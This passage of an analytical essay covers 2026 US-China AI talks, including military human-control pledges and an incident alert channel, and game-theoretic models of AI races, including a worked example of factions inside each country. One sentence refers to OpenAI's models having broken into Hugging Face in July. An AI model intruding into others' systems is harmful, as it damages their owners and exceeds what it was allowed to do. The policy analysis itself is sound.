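The U.S. and Chinese texts from September, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely apart from the name and the date. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology super intelligence, but the Chinese text used "AI" throughout. The difference in wording matters little unless the two sides later disagree about which systems the words cover.

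Bessent and He Lifeng's teams discussed AI during their trade consultations in the days before the September summit. Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The official Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

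The American and Chinese accounts of the Shenzhen talks differ more seriously. Bessent described the military agreement on television on 20 November, the day after the presidents met, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) compares Bessent's words with the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke only of security risks and human control. China's foreign ministry also mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Beijing could later deny having promised anything about its military without contradicting any published text.

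Even Bessent's version is too vague to check. It leaves unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or someone would have to confirm every strike. Neither government has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Both armed forces have reasons to keep the wording loose. Hegseth has announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies.

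### The November meeting and the alert channel

The trade officials still seem to be in charge of the dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to "the responsible department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng are closer to their presidents than the diplomats who met in Geneva were, so they could get a promise approved more quickly. But a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could interrupt the AI talks, and neither man's staff specialises in testing models.

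Bessent set out the agenda in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

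The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that both governments had confirmed a session of their AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place, because coverage describes the preparations but not what anyone said on the day. Trump and Xi had discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the governments might count that as the promised exchange. If they don't, and the officials failed to meet, both sides missed the only deadline they had set. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) in the Russian newspaper AiF.

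The alert channel should be the easiest part of the dialogue to test. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, regularly send each other test messages, so each side knows that the other end is staffed. The United States and China have had less success with crisis calls. After the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. As of mid-November 2026, public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

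### Promising on behalf of companies

A government that promises a rival it will restrain frontier AI is making a promise about work that private companies do. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader breaks a deal because he can't get people at home to carry it out, rather than because he gains from breaking it. Washington would be at high risk of this if it promised Beijing a pause in training. Unless the companies all agreed to stop, Trump would probably need a new law, and the companies would lobby Congress over its terms. If one of them kept training in the meantime, officials in Beijing might think the United States was cheating, even if the president lacked the power to stop the company.

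Governments have solved a similar problem before. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, countries accept international inspections of private chemical plants. The main American chemical industry association supported the treaty, partly because countries outside it would face limits on trade in some chemicals. The Senate approved it 74 to 26, but Congress took until October 1998 to pass a law that made companies comply. Even with industry's support, Congress weakened the promise in that law by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barring inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

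An AI treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so Trump would need some Democratic votes. Some Democrats want far stricter limits on AI than he does. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House, called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump said the same month that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. The range of deals acceptable to both Trump and his critics would therefore be fairly narrow, even before Beijing responded.

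The alert channel also depends on companies, because officials can pass on only what a company has reported or someone else has discovered. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face in July, Chinese officials might have found the intrusion before the US government knew whose models were responsible. A company may hesitate to report an incident if it expects officials to share the details with a rival government.

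Beijing can put more pressure on its companies, as it did in the Manus case, but it would not learn from the CAC's clearance procedure what they were training or using internally. Once a Chinese company has published a model's weights, Beijing cannot make promises about how people in other countries will use them.

Gilad Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), written for the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposes that the US and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Outsiders can at least see when a model has been released. But government testing in the United States is still voluntary, so for now Washington could promise only to ask developers to take part.

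## When does treating each country as one player mislead?

Most formal models of an AI race leave out groups within countries, such as Congress, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and investors. They include only a few players, each with one set of goals. The modeller works out what each player would do if it acted strategically and expected the others to do the same. Such models can explain why rivals might race even though they all fear that racing could cause a disaster. They are less reliable for predicting what a country will do when its next decision depends on who is in charge.

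### What the single-player models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later ones still draw on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster.

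A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, even their own, each of *n* teams chooses this level of safety, up to the maximum of 1:

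*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

Safety falls as enmity grows or more teams join. It rises as the teams' skills vary more widely (a higher *μ*), because cutting corners then makes less difference.

The surprising result concerns information. These chances of disaster for two teams follow from the formulas in the paper:

| Situation | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
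|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, bitter rivals (*μ* = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less, milder rivals (*μ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When everyone's skill is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A team that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster. A team that doesn't know the race is so close has no reason to cut its precautions that far. When teams know only their own skill, weaker teams take fewer precautions, so the danger is greatest when every team is weak. In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's skill, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for them to know only their own skill or everyone's depends on the situation.

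The model's players are "teams", so applying it to countries means assuming that each country acts as one team. Suppose nobody knows anyone's skill and *μ* is 2. Two countries with an enmity of 1 would choose complete safety, but five companies with the same enmity would choose a safety level of only 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster. An analyst who counted two countries when five companies were racing would miss this risk entirely. The companies might mind losing to each other less than the countries would, which would reduce the error. At an enmity of 0.4, the five companies would also choose complete safety.

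In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply similar reasoning to states. They accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and want above all to survive. Under these assumptions, a rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the builders lost control of a system that could defeat armies, their own country's survival would also be at risk. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody race.

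Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the usual argument for racing, which they say treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, where each side wants to do whatever the other does, and both are better off if both hold back.

| What happens | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the trust dilemma |
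|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| You race alone | 4 | 2 |
| You hold back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

With the trust dilemma's illustrative numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore miss a lot and still be good enough. In general, the worse a race would be for both sides, the less trust they need to avoid one.

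Katzke and Futerman also give a reason to doubt that a state would see its interests this way. They warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps one company or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. They consider this a danger to the state, but the few people who expected to be in control might see it as a reason to race.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when self-interest alone would lead two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state can race, with an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI completely safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs *C*, which may be much more than 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest where a small advantage matters a lot, their formulas give these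 results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If one state is ahead, there is also a range of costs at which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. A pause in this model is closer to an agreement to go slowly than to a ban, since one state still wins the race to superintelligence when both have paused.

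Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. Part of their evidence is President Biden's order of October 2023, which required developers to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The policy changed because the power to decide had passed to a new president, even though public fear of AI had not suddenly disappeared. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem, listing "nested games" inside each nation and the American election cycle among the things they left out.

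An analysis can describe a country's resources in detail and still mislead by treating the country as one decision-maker. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) divides a nation's AI power into chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, but a single "focus nation" still decides how to use them. In the United States, private companies own most of the computing power, and they may not want what the government wants.

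### A country with two factions

A small example shows how a division inside each country can change the result. Suppose two countries face these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| Your choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is another trust dilemma. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better if *p* is above 2/3. Two single players who trusted each other could both hold back, and neither would have a reason to start racing.

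Now suppose each country has two factions. A cautious faction, with the payoffs above, is in control with probability 0.6. Otherwise, a racing faction is in control. The racing faction gains an extra 2 whenever its country races, perhaps because racing brings it contracts, budgets or votes. Neither country knows which faction will make the other's decision.

| Racing faction's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
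|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 4 |

The racing faction does better by racing whatever the rival does. So even if the cautious faction always held back, the rival country would hold back only 60 per cent of the time, less than the two-thirds needed to make holding back worthwhile. Holding back would be worth 4 × 0.6, or 2.4, to the cautious faction, and racing would be worth 2.6, so the cautious faction races too. Both countries always race, although the faction more likely to control each would prefer that neither did.

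An analyst who replaced the two factions with one average player would miss this. The racing faction gets an extra 2 from racing and has a 40 per cent chance of being in control, so it adds 0.8 to the average payoff from racing. The average player would get 3.8 from racing alone and 4 from mutual restraint, so two such players could keep a deal if each were at least 94 per cent sure the other would keep it. The real countries could not keep the deal, because one of the two factions is always in control, rather than an average of them.

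The result also depends on whose agreement a country needs before it acts:

| Rule inside each country | Most often the rival could hold back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever is in control decides | 60% of the time | Both countries race |
| Racing needs both factions' consent | Always | Both countries can hold back, if they trust each other |
| Holding back needs both factions' consent | Never | Both countries race |

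If racing needs both factions' consent, the cautious faction can veto it, and each country behaves like the single player in the original game. Mutual restraint is possible again, though mutual racing is still possible. A veto over restraint has the opposite effect. The rules for joining and leaving treaties can create both kinds of veto.

A small change in the cautious faction's chance of holding power can make restraint possible. If that chance rose from 60 to 70 per cent, holding back would be worth 2.8 to the faction and racing 2.7, so restraint would become possible whenever cautious factions were in charge of both countries. It could also help if each government could see which faction was in charge of the other. Two cautious factions could then recognise each other, which would happen 36 per cent of the time at the original 60 per cent chance. Knowing a rival's intentions can therefore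 make a race safer, whereas knowing a rival's skill usually makes it more dangerous in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

The example leaves out several things that might make restraint easier. The factions decide only once, so they cannot build trust slowly or punish a rival next year for racing today. They cannot bargain, although a cautious faction might win over a racing one by offering it the same contracts for safer work. No inspector can warn one side that the other has started to race, although even a late warning might give it time to respond.

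Leaving out companies makes restraint look easier, because a government that chose to hold back might be unable to make its companies stop. The example also leaves out harm to other countries, so both sides could be satisfied with a result that was terrible for everyone else.

Treating the 60 per cent as fixed is also a simplification. Gourevitch, in *Second image reversed*, studies how international pressures shape politics at home. One country's decision to race could strengthen the racing faction in the other, as the Chinese participant at the Shanghai conference feared when the White House published its AI Action Plan. If that decision cut the cautious faction's chance of control from 70 to 60 per cent, even a brief period of racing could make later restraint impossible. But if cautious leaders tended to come to power in both countries at once, perhaps after a frightening accident, each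 would have more reason to trust the other.

### The case for simpler models

A critic could object that this game doesn't need factions, at least when the faction in control decides. Suppose each country is a single player, but its rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it has the racing faction's goals. The calculation is the same. The apparent problem of divided government may therefore be ordinary uncertainty about what the other side wants.

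Bendor and Hammond made a similar point about Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. They argued that Allison compared his organisational and bureaucratic explanations with a very weak version of the unitary actor model. His rational actor largely ignored uncertainty, weighed its options at a single moment and did not think systematically about how an opponent would respond. They concluded that rational choice models "were not given a fair test".

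They also showed that a perfectly united government can look confused. Suppose one country must decide whether to inspect another closely, and the other must decide whether to cheat. If the inspector always looked closely, the other side would never cheat, so the inspections would waste money. If the inspector stopped, the other side would gain by cheating. The only stable solution is for both to be unpredictable. Beijing's conflicting decisions about the H200 in January 2026 might have been deliberate for the same reason.

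Modeling a country's factions separately is useful mainly when a decision needs more than one group's consent, or when control can change hands after a leader has made a promise. Treating the country as one player with secret goals doesn't capture a change of control, because it assumes the goals stay the same from year to year, and a divided country's goals may not.

Krasner (1972) argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that American presidents have much more control than Allison's account implies. A president appoints the agency heads, decides who can speak to him and can dismiss people who oppose him. Agencies make their own policy mainly when he isn't paying attention. Robert Kennedy's job, for example, gave him no claim to a role in the missile crisis, but he was influential because his brother wanted his advice.

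Krasner also disputed some of Allison's evidence. Allison had blamed quarrels between agencies for the ten-day delay before a U-2 photographed the missiles. Krasner attributed only five of those days to the quarrels and the rest to an engine failure and bad weather. Krasner thought Kennedy might well have chosen the blockade even if the Air Force had promised a more precise attack, since Kennedy could still order an air strike if the blockade failed. When Kennedy's advisers decided to bomb an anti-aircraft site after the Soviets shot down a U-2, Kennedy overruled them.

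Later research gave the critics some support. David Welch reviewed this research in *The Organizational Process and Bureaucratic Politics Paradigms* (1992) and found only weak evidence that officials' jobs determine their views or that routines constrain leaders. McNamara ran the Pentagon but was one of the less warlike of Kennedy's advisers. Bessent's job also did not predict his reported position on Megaspeed in 2026.

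Krasner's argument explains some of Trump's decisions well. Trump chose most of the officials who disagreed about AI and could have overruled any of them. But a president who decides alone may still be hard to predict if his decision depends on who reaches him first, as it seemed to when Sacks phoned him about the May executive order. Krasner would say that Trump chose to take the call, which is a good reason to hold Trump responsible but wouldn't have helped anyone forecast the decision the day before.

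Pressure from a rival can also make internal differences matter less. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers compared a threatened state to a house on fire. An observer can predict that the people inside will run for the exits without knowing their personalities. If China were clearly months away from a decisive military advantage, Hegseth, Bessent and Sacks might all want the same response. But the comparison works best when everyone recognizes the danger. American officials disagree about how dangerous frontier models are and about what Beijing is trying to build, so the same foreign news can lead them to recommend opposite policies.

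In a crisis, leaders often take decisions away from the usual agencies. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy spent most of his time on the missiles and decided how to treat individual ships. Krasner thought this made treating the government as one player a better model of how Kennedy chose his policy, but he conceded that Kennedy struggled to control how others carried it out. The Navy was forcing Soviet submarines to the surface before the president and his advisers knew it had made contact with them. Krasner also accepted that a leader with little time may have to choose from the options the agencies have ready.

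An AI crisis could leave even less time. Employees and automated monitors, working to limits such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, would make the most urgent decisions before a president took charge of the government's response.

Allison's critics were also writing about officials whom a president could dismiss. Bendor and Hammond thought he might still have to bargain with officials who had powerful supporters outside the executive branch, while those who only knew things he didn't would have to influence him in subtler ways. AI companies have both such supporters and knowledge that Trump lacks, and he cannot dismiss their chief executives. Krasner's case is therefore much stronger for decisions such as export controls than for decisions such as whether to start a training run.

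### Choosing a model

An analyst can begin by listing everyone who could take the risky step alone and everyone who could stop it. If the same leader is the only person on each list, the country is close to a single player. If several companies could take the step without permission, the country will tend to behave like the company most eager to take it.

The number of AI developers in a country also affects what it is likely to achieve. Bendor and Hammond describe how the US Navy had several teams work separately on a vital part of its Polaris missile, so that one failure would not delay the whole project. If five AI laboratories each had an independent 30 per cent chance of reaching a goal by a certain date, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. An analyst who looked only at the best laboratory would underestimate the country's chance at 30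 per cent.

The next step is to compare what the people on the list would gain from each outcome. Officials who want the same thing may still disagree about the facts, and evidence might settle the disagreement. For example, two officials who both want to protect American banks could disagree about whether a model can break into them until someone tests it. Nvidia, however, would want to sell chips to China almost regardless of the test result. Better evidence often resolves differences of belief, so they are a weaker reason than conflicting interests to model the country as divided.

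The length of the promise also matters. Suppose a cautious faction is in power today, has a 90 per cent chance of keeping power each year, and cannot regain it once lost. Its chance of still being in power would be 73 per cent after three years and 66 per cent after four. With the payoffs in the example, a rival could trust the country to hold back three years from now but not four. Treating the country as one player might therefore be harmless for a six-week pause but a serious mistake for a ten-year agreement.

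Finally, treating a country as one player can mislead when officials can't make its companies comply. If a government promises that something will never happen, being able to punish a company afterwards is not enough. For example, the Commerce Department could restrict Fable within hours, but it had no comparable order ready for a training run.

Applied to four questions about frontier AI, these tests give different answers:

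| Question | How to treat the countries | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Will Beijing let an American company buy a leading Chinese AI start-up? | China as one player | The state has shown, in the Manus case, that it can undo such a sale |
| Will Washington or Beijing let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons? | Each as one player, at first | Governments own the weapons, and leaders have strong reasons to keep control of them |
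| Will Washington still allow H200 sales in a year? | The United States as several factions | Officials disagree, Nvidia gains from sales, and whoever has influence may change |
| Will American companies stop training if Chinese ones do? | Each company as a separate player | The companies compete, and Trump would probably need a new law to stop them all |

The nuclear question might need a more detailed model later, because armed forces could automate warning systems step by step without any leader deciding to give up control.

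If the tests disagree, the forecast is worth making twice, once with each country as a single player and once with the most important factions or companies as separate players. If both versions give the same answer, the simple one is good enough. If they differ, the analyst should find out which person or rule causes the difference. It might be, for example, an official who can sign an export-control letter alone.
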